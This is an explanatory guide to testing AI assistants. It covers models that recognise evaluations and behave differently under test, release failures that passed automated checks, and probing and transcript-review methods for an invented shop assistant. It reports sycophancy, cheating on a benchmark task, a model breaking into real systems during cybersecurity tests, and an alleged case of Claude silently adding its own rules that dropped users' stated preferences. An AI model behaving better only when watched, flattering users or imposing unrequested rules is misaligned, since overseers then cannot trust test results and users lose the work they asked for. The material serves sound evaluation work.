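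The written reasoning of more recent models also raises the possibility that they are being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, published new measurements in December 2026. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), says that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

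Newer models don't always mention being tested more often. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found explicit mentions of an alignment test in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. These figures count only what a model writes down, so a fall could mean that models recognise tests less often or just that they write about it less. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both how well a model can tell tests from real use and how likely it is to do so.

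Realistic tests, such as replayed conversations, can be much harder for a model to recognise than traditional ones, such as coding benchmarks. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled 5.1% of replayed traffic as evaluations, about the same as for real traffic (5.4%), compared with almost 100% of traditional tests.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

A high rate of test recognition makes a good result weaker evidence about real use, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong, because a model can identify a situation as a likely test and still behave as it would have otherwise. To show that the result is wrong, researchers have to change whether the model identifies its situation as a test, or compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use.

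Some experiments suggest that models behave better when they think they are being tested. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one in which researchers removed the reasoning about evaluation from a model's chain of thought, and the model's covert behaviour increased. A forum post by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a simpler experiment on a task built to tempt models into cheating. Adding a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The post covers a couple of days' work and describes its results as very tentative.

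OpenAI found a difference in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models handled these situations correctly less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling the agents they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation measured shifted the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting them in opposite directions. The gap was largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

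These findings can be reconciled, because the line in peralice's experiment mentions measuring behaviour and so hints at the test's purpose as well as its existence. A model that guesses the purpose correctly can do what the test rewards, and one that guesses wrongly may do something it wouldn't do for a real user. The bare announcement's lack of effect is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the agents may already have suspected a test.

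A developer therefore can't correct for test recognition by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse than the score indicates. It may be better or worse, depending on the model and what it thinks the test is about. A model can also correctly recognise that it is in a test but be wrong about what the test includes. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the prompt described a simulation without internet access, but the systems that Claude broke into were real.

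Clean results on serious risks are the hardest to interpret. When AISI tested whether Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research, neither model attempted it spontaneously. AISI calls this encouraging but not sufficient, because the models may have behaved differently under test and the test covered only a limited number of scenarios. More trials of the same scenarios without a failure would lower the upper bound on the failure rate, but would not resolve either problem.

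Most of this evidence comes from tests of safety and honesty, where a model that recognises the test can guess which behaviour the tester wants. This is less of a risk for the shop's question about the lamp, because the model has to give the delivery date whether or not it recognises the test. The risk is greater when a test gives the assistant a chance to break the refund policy or falsely claim to have checked something.

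To check whether the assistant behaves differently in tests, staff could grade 200 live refund conversations with the harness's criteria and compare the pass rate with the suite's. If the live rate is lower, the assistant may be recognising the tests, but harder requests or faults in the live system could also be causes. To isolate recognition, the developers could run the same cases with and without a sentence announcing a test of the assistant's honesty. A clear change would show that the assistant's behaviour depends on what it believes about the test. If nothing changed, the result would be less conclusive, because the assistant might have recognised the test without the sentence.

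Manual probing has the same weakness. A person who sends twenty strange requests in a row from an account with no orders may look even less like a customer than a test case does. Continuing from a real conversation gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested, but each unusual question added makes the conversation less like ordinary use.

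## Which failures passed automated tests and were noticed by people?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each released changes that looked fine in testing but drew complaints from users. Their published accounts of three such cases give enough detail to compare what changed, what the tests measured and how the developers found the cause.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was **sycophantic**, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

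The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal (a score that training teaches the model to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

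Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The offline results generally looked good, and the A/B test users seemed to like the new version. None of these tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's written standard for its models, explicitly discourages it.

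The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault. Such tests measure, among other things, how often users click thumbs up, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on those clicks. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on that measure whether or not its advice is good. People can also approve of conversations that are bad for them. According to The Decoder, a news site, an Anthropic study found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received more thumbs-up than average. In some of these conversations, people asked the model to make everyday decisions for them.

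Another possibility, raised by Lambert (2025) in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is that the new version was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only in personal reflection and debate. The A/B test's average over all users would then look good despite the harm to a minority.

OpenAI's expert testers also talked to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their unease and the favourable numbers, and it decided to launch the model. Lambert estimates that a release like this involves hundreds of measurements, and argues that researchers are trained to trust measurements over gut feelings.

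OpenAI now considers the launch the wrong decision. The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, because nobody has published how often expert testers feel uneasy about versions that turn out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about half of all new versions, their unease is weak evidence. It would have been more useful with the transcripts that caused it, because somebody could have checked them for a common fault.

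By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem from user feedback and internal monitoring. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that personality and other behavioural problems could block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to consider an extra trial phase with volunteers.

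### Three changes to Claude Code

In early March 2026 Anthropic began investigating complaints that its coding agent, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three separate changes:

| Change | In effect | What users got |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Less capable answers |
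| Old reasoning cleared from sessions left idle for over an hour, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Lower-quality code |

The model's API was unaffected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms varied widely depending on when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on. The complaints therefore didn't look like reports of one bug.

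**The lower default** set Claude Code's effort, which controls how long the model reasons, to medium instead of high. At high effort, Claude Code sometimes took so long that it appeared frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, and the company accepted the loss. The tests couldn't show how much users would mind it. Users soon complained, and Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, so the company changed it back to high.

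**The idle-session bug** came from an attempt to save time and money. Claude Code sends the model its earlier reasoning with every request, so that the model can see why it made each edit. A temporary store called a cache makes this cheap while a session is active, but the stored text expires after a period without use. Anthropic decided that the first request after an hour's break should leave out the older reasoning, and that later requests should include the full history again. In simplified form, this is what happened instead:

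```
intended:
    first request after an hour idle:  leave out older reasoning
    every later request:               send reasoning in full

actual:
    first request after an hour idle:  leave out older reasoning
    every later request:               keep only the latest block

of reasoning, drop the rest
```

The model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Each request also did not match the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

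The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only after an hour's break, and a test that stopped one message later could still have missed it, because the code was meant to drop the older reasoning once. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, including those in which staff tested the public version. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

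Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes. The reviewer found the bug when it used Claude Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This suggests that a better automated check could have caught the bug before release. The evidence is limited because the investigators already knew which changes to examine, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

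**The length limits** were meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, so Anthropic released the limits. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each and used a broader set of tests. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits.

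Anthropic gives no margin of error for the 3%, and anyone who tries many prompt lines on many tests will find some drops by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared in both models. A harness like the invented shop's would almost certainly have missed the difference, since 50 cases with three trials each can detect only falls of about 17 points or more.

Anthropic credits users with making the fixes possible, especially those who sent feedback from within the product or posted reproducible examples. At first, their reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. The company had faced the same difficulty about seven months earlier. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, users began reporting poor responses in early August 2025, but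 the reports weren't numerous and persistent enough to prompt an investigation until late August. That investigation found three infrastructure bugs.

After the 2026 episode, Anthropic said more of its staff would use the exact version customers have. Every change to Claude Code's system prompt now has to go through a broad set of tests on each model. Changes that might make the model less capable will reach users gradually, after a longer trial period.

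### Goblins in OpenAI's models

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often in their metaphors. One "little goblin" in a reply is harmless, and no test score fell.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign of ChatGPT's overuse of "goblin" and "gremlin" to November 2025. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the two words a few times asked the team to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming.

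After GPT-5.4 came out, staff and users noticed a much larger increase. This time OpenAI looked at where the words appeared, and found them concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's several personality styles. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per reply in the rest of ChatGPT.

The system prompt for Nerdy asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. To explain the rest, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs with those words. The reward may not have favoured the words themselves, since replies containing them are probably playful in other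 ways too, but training would have made the words more common either way.

That left the goblins in replies from people who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI tracked both groups during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. It concludes that the habit spread from one condition to the other, and describes how later training could have strengthened it:

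1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies contain creature words.
3. The model uses those words more often.
4. OpenAI reuses some of the model's replies as examples for further training.
5. The model learns the habit again, now without the Nerdy prompt.

The data used for GPT-5.5 fit this explanation. They contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and a further search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most of the mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

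OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. Staff who tried the model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans mentioning creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

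### Failures that appear only in long tasks

Tests can also miss a failure because they end too soon, according to accounts published in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that tests designed for shorter tasks had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and restored limited access after adding safeguards.

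A dispute in November 2026 may involve a similar gap. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Jake Kozloski, the head of the dating service Keeper, accused Claude of secretly adding rules to the company's matchmaking code to ignore members' stated preferences about skin tone. *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences* (Faisal, 2026) adds his claim that when a member marked both light skin and blue eyes as very important, the code dropped the whole entry, including the eye colour. Keeper says this affected about 6.5% of the members who had written preferences about looks.

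Anthropic denies training Claude to sabotage work. Its spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus wrote that some reports look like "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it makes for itself during long tasks. He advised users to ask Claude to review and remove such rules. Some users suspect a deliberate policy, partly because Anthropic built hidden limits on certain tasks into Claude Fable 5 in June. Anthropic later apologised for those limits.

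The evidence on both sides consists mainly of social media posts, so the cause remains uncertain. If Anthropic's explanation is right, a test case that starts with an empty history would rarely show the fault, because the model would have had no time to make the rules. A programmer could easily test for the damage itself by entering a member who wants blue eyes and light skin, then checking that the code keeps both preferences. Kozloski found the alleged changes through an audit with another model, Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

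### Why the tests missed them

The failures have little in common except that the tests passed or showed only a small loss. Each would have needed a different remedy:

| Failure | Why testing didn't prevent it | What might have |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | No test measured it | Cases in which the user is wrong and wants agreement |
| Lower default effort | The tests showed a small loss, which Anthropic accepted | Trying the new default on some users first |
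| Idle-session bug | No test reproduced the state that triggered it | A case with an hour's break and several messages after it |
| Length limits | The set of tests was too narrow | A broader set, run with and without the new lines |
| Goblins | No single reply was wrong | Comparing word counts between versions over many replies |
| Unwanted acts by OpenAI's long-running model | The tests covered shorter tasks | Tests as long as real use |

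Running the existing test cases more times would not have helped with any of these failures, except perhaps the length limits, if an existing test had been just too small to show the drop. The idle-session bug resembles the invented shop's gift-card fault because it happened reliably once a session reached the right state. None of the three main cases involved rare random failures, which do require thousands of trials.

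The goblins are the hardest failure to catch with a harness that grades one reply at a time. A rule that fails any reply containing "goblin" would also fail a legitimate answer about folklore, and someone would have to think of goblins before writing it. Comparing how often every word appears in replies from two versions of the model avoids both problems. It produces a list of words whose use has changed, and a person can decide which changes matter. For rare words, this method needs far more text than a small suite supplies.

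The shop could have all of these faults on a smaller scale. Its assistant might agree with a customer who wrongly insists that the refund period is 60 days. The scaffold might drop the order number from the conversation before a customer replies the next morning. The assistant might start calling every parcel a "little traveller". The first two faults need one new test case each, and the third needs someone to read the replies in bulk or count how often words appear in them.

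### What people missed

People did not always do better than the tests. OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o but didn't identify the flattery. Anthropic's staff used Claude Code throughout the weeks of complaints but did not at first reproduce the problems, partly because their version differed from the customers'. OpenAI's staff recognised the goblins in GPT-5.5 immediately, but they had known what to look for since November.

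Users can also believe that a model has got worse when it hasn't. Complaints tend to follow a few weeks after a launch, and NinjaHawk (2026) checked them in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*. NinjaHawk screened 2,336 public exam questions, chose 78 that Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, since those are the most sensitive to small changes, and ran them every day for 34 days. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that, with no significant change. A fall of up to about five points on these questions in the last period remains plausible, but the test would have detected any large decline in the model's ability to answer them.

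The same project would probably have found nothing wrong in March and April 2026 either, when users' complaints were justified. It runs a fixed version of Claude Code with fixed settings, so that any change in the score must come from the model or its servers. Anthropic's three faults were in Claude Code itself, the part this test keeps fixed. A steady score therefore can't show whether complaints are justified unless the test runs the product as users receive it.

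Model judges can find faults that users overlook. In work described on its alignment blog, OpenAI used them to check real conversations for violations of the Model Spec. The judges found problems users had complained about, problems that showed only in a slight change of tone, and some that users apparently hadn't noticed. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation.

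Most of the evidence in the three main cases came from very large groups of users, who together try far more situations than any test team. Two developers who spend an afternoon with a model might not find the same faults. The evidence for small groups is thinner: a few testers' unease about GPT-4o, one researcher's hunch about goblins, and the experience of staff who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex.

Published failures are also a selected sample. Companies rarely publicly explain a fault that a routine test caught before release, and nobody can explain one that neither tests nor people have noticed. Some faults are already on record but unread. Anthropic found the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests in saved transcripts only after an incident at OpenAI led it to look. These cases show that automated tests and people can each miss serious faults, but not how often. Estimating that would require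 applying both methods to the same versions of a model, including versions chosen without regard to any known fault, and counting what each method found.

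## How do people probe a model for edge cases?

In manual probing, a person interacts with a model in an open-ended way, using each answer to guide the next message. People do this to look for **edge cases**, which are legitimate but rare or unusual inputs and situations that the designers may not have considered. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues found in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) that 12 of 19 interviewees who build products on language models start with informal checks by hand, often called "vibe checks". One considered these checks "irreplaceable", but only three could explain at all clearly what they do. Writing down a question, setting a time limit and saving transcripts make the work easier to explain and build on.

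### A session, step by step

In 2000 the software tester Jonathan Bach proposed organising exploratory work into sessions of limited length, each with a written mission known as a charter. The charter that testers received in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues, 2014) lists the features to test, the goal, the approach and the problems to look for. One for the invented shop might read:

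```
Question:  When a customer's account of an order disagrees with
           the shop's records, which does the assistant act on?
Time:      60 minutes, on a copy of the test shop
Try:       refunds, delivery questions, both in one conversation
Look for:  wrong refunds, promises outside the policy,
           actions nobody asked for, anything odd
Save:      every transcript, the refund table, the settings
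```

The tester spends the first ten minutes acting as an ordinary customer, asking where their lamp is and trying to return a cracked kettle. They learn how the assistant normally replies, which makes an odd reply easier to recognise.

Next, the tester picks a simple request and changes one thing about it at a time. Here the request is for a refund on the desk, which the assistant should refuse because the desk arrived 75 days ago. Each row is a fresh conversation, and the results are invented:

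| What changes | What the tester sends | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "I've changed my mind about order 1019. Please refund it." | Refuses, citing the 30-day limit |
| Wording | "any chance of my money back for 1019?" | Refuses |
| Language | The same request in Polish | Refuses, but in English |
| Length | The same request after 600 words about moving house | Refuses |
| Order of turns | A question about the lamp, then the request | Refuses |
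| Missing information | "Please refund the desk." | Asks for the order number |
| Conflicting information | "Order 1019 only came last week. Please refund it." | Refunds 180.00 |
| Interruption | The request, then "So can I have it?" the next morning | Refuses |

For the last row, the tester moves the test shop's date forward instead of waiting overnight. Interruptions are worth trying because they change what the scaffold sends to the model, as in Claude Code's idle-session bug.

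If the tester had changed the language and the delivery date together, they wouldn't know which had caused the refund. But in the experiment by Afzal and colleagues, 102 of the 292 faults that exploring testers found appeared only when at least two particular inputs were combined. After trying the single changes, the tester can try pairs, such as the false date in Polish.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) lists further ideas, drawn from a survey of 51 users and from 40 public comparisons of models. People also vary how complex the task is, how much background they give, who they claim to be, how vague the request is, how tight its constraints are and whether they supply a document to work from.

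The refund of 180.00 is plainly wrong, so the tester sends the same message again to a fresh copy of the shop and then tries similar messages. They can also ask the assistant why it issued the refund, but the reply is more model output and may not describe the real cause. They write down anything odd that is unrelated to the charter, such as the English reply to a Polish customer, for another session.

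Saving every conversation is easiest when the tester talks to the model through the same `run_assistant` function the harness uses. The program then stores each one like any other trial, so the tester only has to note what seemed odd.

### What a person adds

No test case in the shop's suite checks the language of a reply, so the harness would have passed the English one. The tester noticed it because it was a strange way to treat a customer. Whether it matters depends on how many of the shop's customers write in Polish, which the transcript can't show.

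It takes some effort to turn a reaction like this into a criterion. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed someone who works on an educational product and keeps a growing list of "quality markers". Whenever this person dislikes an output, they work out exactly what they dislike and add it to the list, which then becomes a set of evaluation criteria. Another interviewee, who built a creative writing assistant, ran the same prompt for many characters, read the lines aloud and gave each a mark out of ten for whether it sounded like a real person. They kept these subjective marks in a spreadsheet so that they could compare them.

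Developers can also misjudge which errors matter. An interviewee who tests voice systems for cars described think-aloud sessions in which the model does something only roughly related to the user's request. The technical staff see a bug, but the user says, "that was so cool. It just did what I wanted." In a medical product, however, one wrong word can reverse the meaning of a clinical report. The shop should therefore include someone from customer support in its sessions, since they know which mistakes make customers angry enough to come back.

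Finding a failure doesn't reveal which part of the system to change. Several interviewees had collected plenty of results but couldn't tell whether the prompt, the document search or the model had caused the failures. A tester can narrow down the cause during a session by sending the same message with the previous prompt, or by checking whether the tool returned the right data.

### Exploring compared with following a script

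Software engineers have run three controlled experiments on whether testers find more faults by exploring or by following written test cases. Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius ran the first in 2007. *Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013) describes it and reports a repeat without a time limit. Afzal and colleagues ran the third. All three experiments used the text editor jEdit, which had both real faults and faults the researchers had planted.

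| | First experiment | Repeat | Afzal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 79 students | 51 students | 46 students, 24 professionals |
| Design | Everyone used both methods | Everyone used both methods | 35 people per method |
| Time for testing | 90 minutes per method | No limit | 90 minutes, including writing the test cases |
| Faults per tester, exploring | 7.04 | 5.47 | 8.34 |
| Faults per tester, scripted | 6.37 | 6.06 | 1.83 |

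The differences in the first two experiments are small, point in opposite directions and could be due to chance (p = 0.088 and 0.093). The third shows a large gap mainly because the scripted group had to write its test cases within the 90 minutes. In the first experiment, students had spent about seven hours writing theirs beforehand.

The benefit of exploring was therefore the time it saved. In the repeat, students spent an average of 4.6 hours exploring and 19.5 hours writing and running test cases. Their individual rates averaged 1.49 faults per hour for exploring and 0.33 for scripted testing. Students also filed fewer mistaken or duplicate reports when exploring (1.84 per person versus 2.90). Itkonen and Mäntylä suggest that people following a script may report each mismatch separately without considering its cause.

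The evidence that exploring finds different kinds of fault is weaker. In the third experiment, 10% of the faults the exploring group found needed a combination of three or more inputs, compared with 3% for the scripted group. In the repeat, where the scripted testers had as much time as they wanted, the two methods found nearly the same mix of faults.

These results apply only partly to language models. The scripted testers ran their cases by hand, whereas a harness reruns them every night using only compute. A text editor usually behaves the same way each time, and its manual states what it should do, so a tester can usually confirm a fault at once. The editor also had many faults, and Itkonen and Mäntylä warn against applying their results to software with very few, which describes an assistant that already passes its suite. The experiments support exploring before writing detailed test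 cases, but they don't compare exploring with an automated harness.

### Reading transcripts of past use

Customers also try unusual inputs, and the shop already has the results in its logs. Anthropic recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, adapt a method from qualitative research for this purpose:

1. Collect about 100 transcripts that cover different users and tasks.
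2. Read at least 30 without a model's help, and write a free note about anything that seems wrong.
3. Concentrate at first on the earliest failure in each transcript, because it may have caused the later ones.
4. Group the notes into types of failure and count each type.
5. Have a coding agent search the remaining transcripts for similar failures, and accept or reject each suggestion.
6. Stop when further transcripts neither reveal a new type nor change an existing one.

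The first notes on the shop's conversations might look like this:

```
conv 014   told customer the courier broke the kettle, can't know that
conv 022   refund correct, but English reply to a Polish message
conv 031   "let me see what I can do" about a refund on day 50
conv 047   blames the courier again
```

These failures fall into three types: an unsupported claim about the courier (two), the wrong language (one) and a hint at an exception (one). A reader could spot the courier claim without having defined it as a failure beforehand.

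Husain and Shankar (2026) advise in *How many examples do I need for an eval?* that a person read the first 30 transcripts without a model, because its early guesses can influence what the reader sees. A model can also lose information when it groups the reader's notes. Bakshi (2025), in *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader*, recounts a lesson from Husain and Shankar's course in which ChatGPT left out the category "Did not invoke tool". *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) describes the risk that a model files repeated complaints about "lag" under general performance problems, so the team never learns that customers are waiting too long.

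The figures of 30 and 100 are rules of thumb from consulting and teaching, not experimental results. In a passage that Willison quotes from *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* (2025), Husain says that error analysis and evaluation took 60% to 80% of development time on their projects. If the staff chose transcripts for variety, the counts help them decide what to investigate, but measuring how common each failure is requires a random sample.

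Transcripts from the harness deserve the same attention, including those of trials that passed. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts a talk by Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic. A newer model appeared to beat its predecessor by nine points on a data analysis test. Before passing the result on, Buleandra read the transcripts and saw that the newer model tended to cap the number of rows its database queries returned. The cap avoided a defect in the harness, and much of the gain disappeared once Buleandra fixed the defect. This account is second-hand, and it comes from a company that hosted the talk and sells evaluation software. It fits Anthropic's own rule not to take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts.

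### When to stop reading

The last step of Husain and Shankar's method relies on a run of transcripts with no surprises, and such a run can happen by luck. The **Good–Turing estimate** makes better use of the same notes:

```
chance that the next failure is of a new type = f1 / n

f1: number of failure types seen exactly once
n:  number of failures seen in total
```

Suppose the shop's staff read 400 conversations chosen at random. They find a failure in 40 of them and record one per conversation:

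| Type of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Hints at an exception to the policy | 12 |
| Blames the courier without evidence | 8 |
| Replies in the wrong language | 5 |
| Asks for information the customer has already given | 3 |
| Two other types, seen twice each | 4 |
| Eight other types, seen once each | 8 |

The chance that the next failure is of a new type is about 8/40, or 20%, because eight of the 40 failures were of types that occurred only once. If we set aside one of the 40 at random, its type will be missing from the other 39 only if it is one of those eight.

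Dividing the number of failure types seen only once by the number of conversations, instead of failures, estimates the chance that the next conversation contains a new type. Here that chance is about 8/400, or 2%, so the staff can expect to read roughly 50 more conversations to find one, which takes two and a half hours at three minutes each. If they read another 400 and six types have then occurred only once, the chance falls to 6/800, and finding the next new type will take nearly seven hours. That may be worthwhile if the next type could be a leaked address, but not if the remaining failures are likely to be clumsy phrases.

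A run without surprises is much less informative. If each conversation had a 2% chance of revealing a new type, the staff would still read 50 in a row without finding one 36% of the time. *STADS* (2018) applies the estimate to ordinary software. In one example, a fuzzer, a program that feeds randomly altered inputs to other software, was looking for new paths through the code of an image library. Between 12 and 24 hours into the run, the Good–Turing estimate fell about tenfold, from 7 new paths per million inputs to 0.8. Yet the time since the last new path had dropped from 18 minutes to 31 seconds, which would suggest that discoveries were speeding up.

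A related formula from *STADS*, the Chao1 estimate, gives a rough total for the number of types:

```
total = types seen + (n-1)/n · f1² / (2·f2)
      = 14 + 0.975 · 64/4
      = about 30

f2: number of types seen exactly twice
```

By this estimate, the staff have seen fewer than half of the types. The estimate depends heavily on `f2`, which is only two here. If three types had been seen twice and the other figures were unchanged, the estimated total would be about 24.

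The Good–Turing estimate rests on four assumptions:

- The conversations are independent random draws from the same source as future ones. A new product or a Christmas rush would break this assumption.
- What the staff have already found doesn't affect what they read next. An agent that searches for known failures adds repeats, which makes the estimate too low.
- The staff sort failures consistently. Splitting a type into finer ones usually creates more that occur once and so raises the estimate.
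- The staff recognise every failure. One that all of them overlook never enters the count.

Testers in a probing session deliberately break the second assumption by pursuing anything odd. The estimate therefore suits a random sample of transcripts, but a probing session needs a time limit instead.

It is also imprecise for small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee, due to McAllester and Ortiz, that holds however common or rare the different types are:

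```
error is at most  1/n + 2.42 · sqrt( ln(4/γ) / n )
with probability at least 1 - γ
```

For 40 failures and 95% confidence, this worst-case bound allows an error of 83 percentage points, which rules out almost nothing. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 2,600 failures. Typical errors are much smaller, and a common approximation gives a 95% range of about 4% to 36% for the shop's 20% estimate. The estimate can help the staff decide whether to read for another afternoon or another month, but it can't guarantee that they have found everything.

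If the staff have found no failures, they can classify ordinary behaviour instead. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimate then gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error. Suppose 12 sequences of tool calls occurred only once in the 400 conversations. The chance of a new sequence in the next conversation is about 3%, so the chance of a new fault that shows up as a new sequence is no higher. The bound doesn't cover faults in what the assistant writes.

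### From a strange refund to a test case

The false delivery date is now recorded in a single saved transcript. Turning that transcript into a regression test takes five steps. All the results below are invented.

To reproduce the failure, the tester replays the message to a fresh copy of the shop until the wrong refund appears again. This conversation has only one message, but if the failure had appeared in the tenth, the tester would first remove earlier messages one at a time and keep only those needed to trigger it. Bakshi's course notes also recommend reproducing a failure from a long conversation in a simpler form where possible.

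To estimate how often the failure occurs, the tester runs 20 new trials. The assistant issues the wrong refund in six of them, or 30%, with a Wilson interval of 15% to 52%. The tester leaves out the original conversation because they investigated it only because it failed, and including it would bias the estimate upward.

**Find its boundary.** The tester runs 20 trials of each of several similar messages:

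| Message | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|
| "Order 1019 only came last week. Please refund it." | 6 |
| "Order 1019 only came on 13 March. Please refund it." | 9 |
| "Order 1019 came two months ago. Please refund it." | 0 |
| "Please refund order 1019." | 0 |
| The first message, after the assistant has said that the desk arrived on 4 January | 0 |

The failure seems to occur only when the customer gives a false date inside the 30-day period, and to stop once the assistant has stated the real date. The difference between six and nine failures could easily be chance, but the difference between none and six is less likely to be (p = 0.02). No failures in 20 trials is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The transcripts show that the assistant looked up the order every time, so it had the correct date but accepted the customer's.

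**Write cases on both sides.** First the shop has to decide what the assistant should do, because couriers' records are sometimes wrong and the customer may be telling the truth. Suppose it decides that the record counts and that staff will handle disputes. The two cases use the same sentence, and only the order differs:

```
id:      claim-too-late-01
message: "Order 1019 only came last week. Please refund it."
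pass if: the refund table is empty

id:      claim-in-time-01
message: "Order 1077 only came last week. Please refund it."
pass if: the refund table holds exactly one refund,
         for order 1077, of 40.00
```

Without the second case, an assistant that distrusted every customer who mentioned a date would pass.

To validate the grader, the tester reads all 20 saved trials of the first message, which already include good and bad behaviour, and compares their own verdicts with the grader's. The grader correctly fails the six trials with wrong refunds, but it passes two of the other 14 in which the assistant wrote "Your refund is on its way" and issued nothing. The case needs a second check, and the shop can use its existing model judge for forbidden promises. Building a new judge would take a lot of work, since Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples for each type of failure.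 A rule in code may need only a few examples that should pass and a few that should fail.

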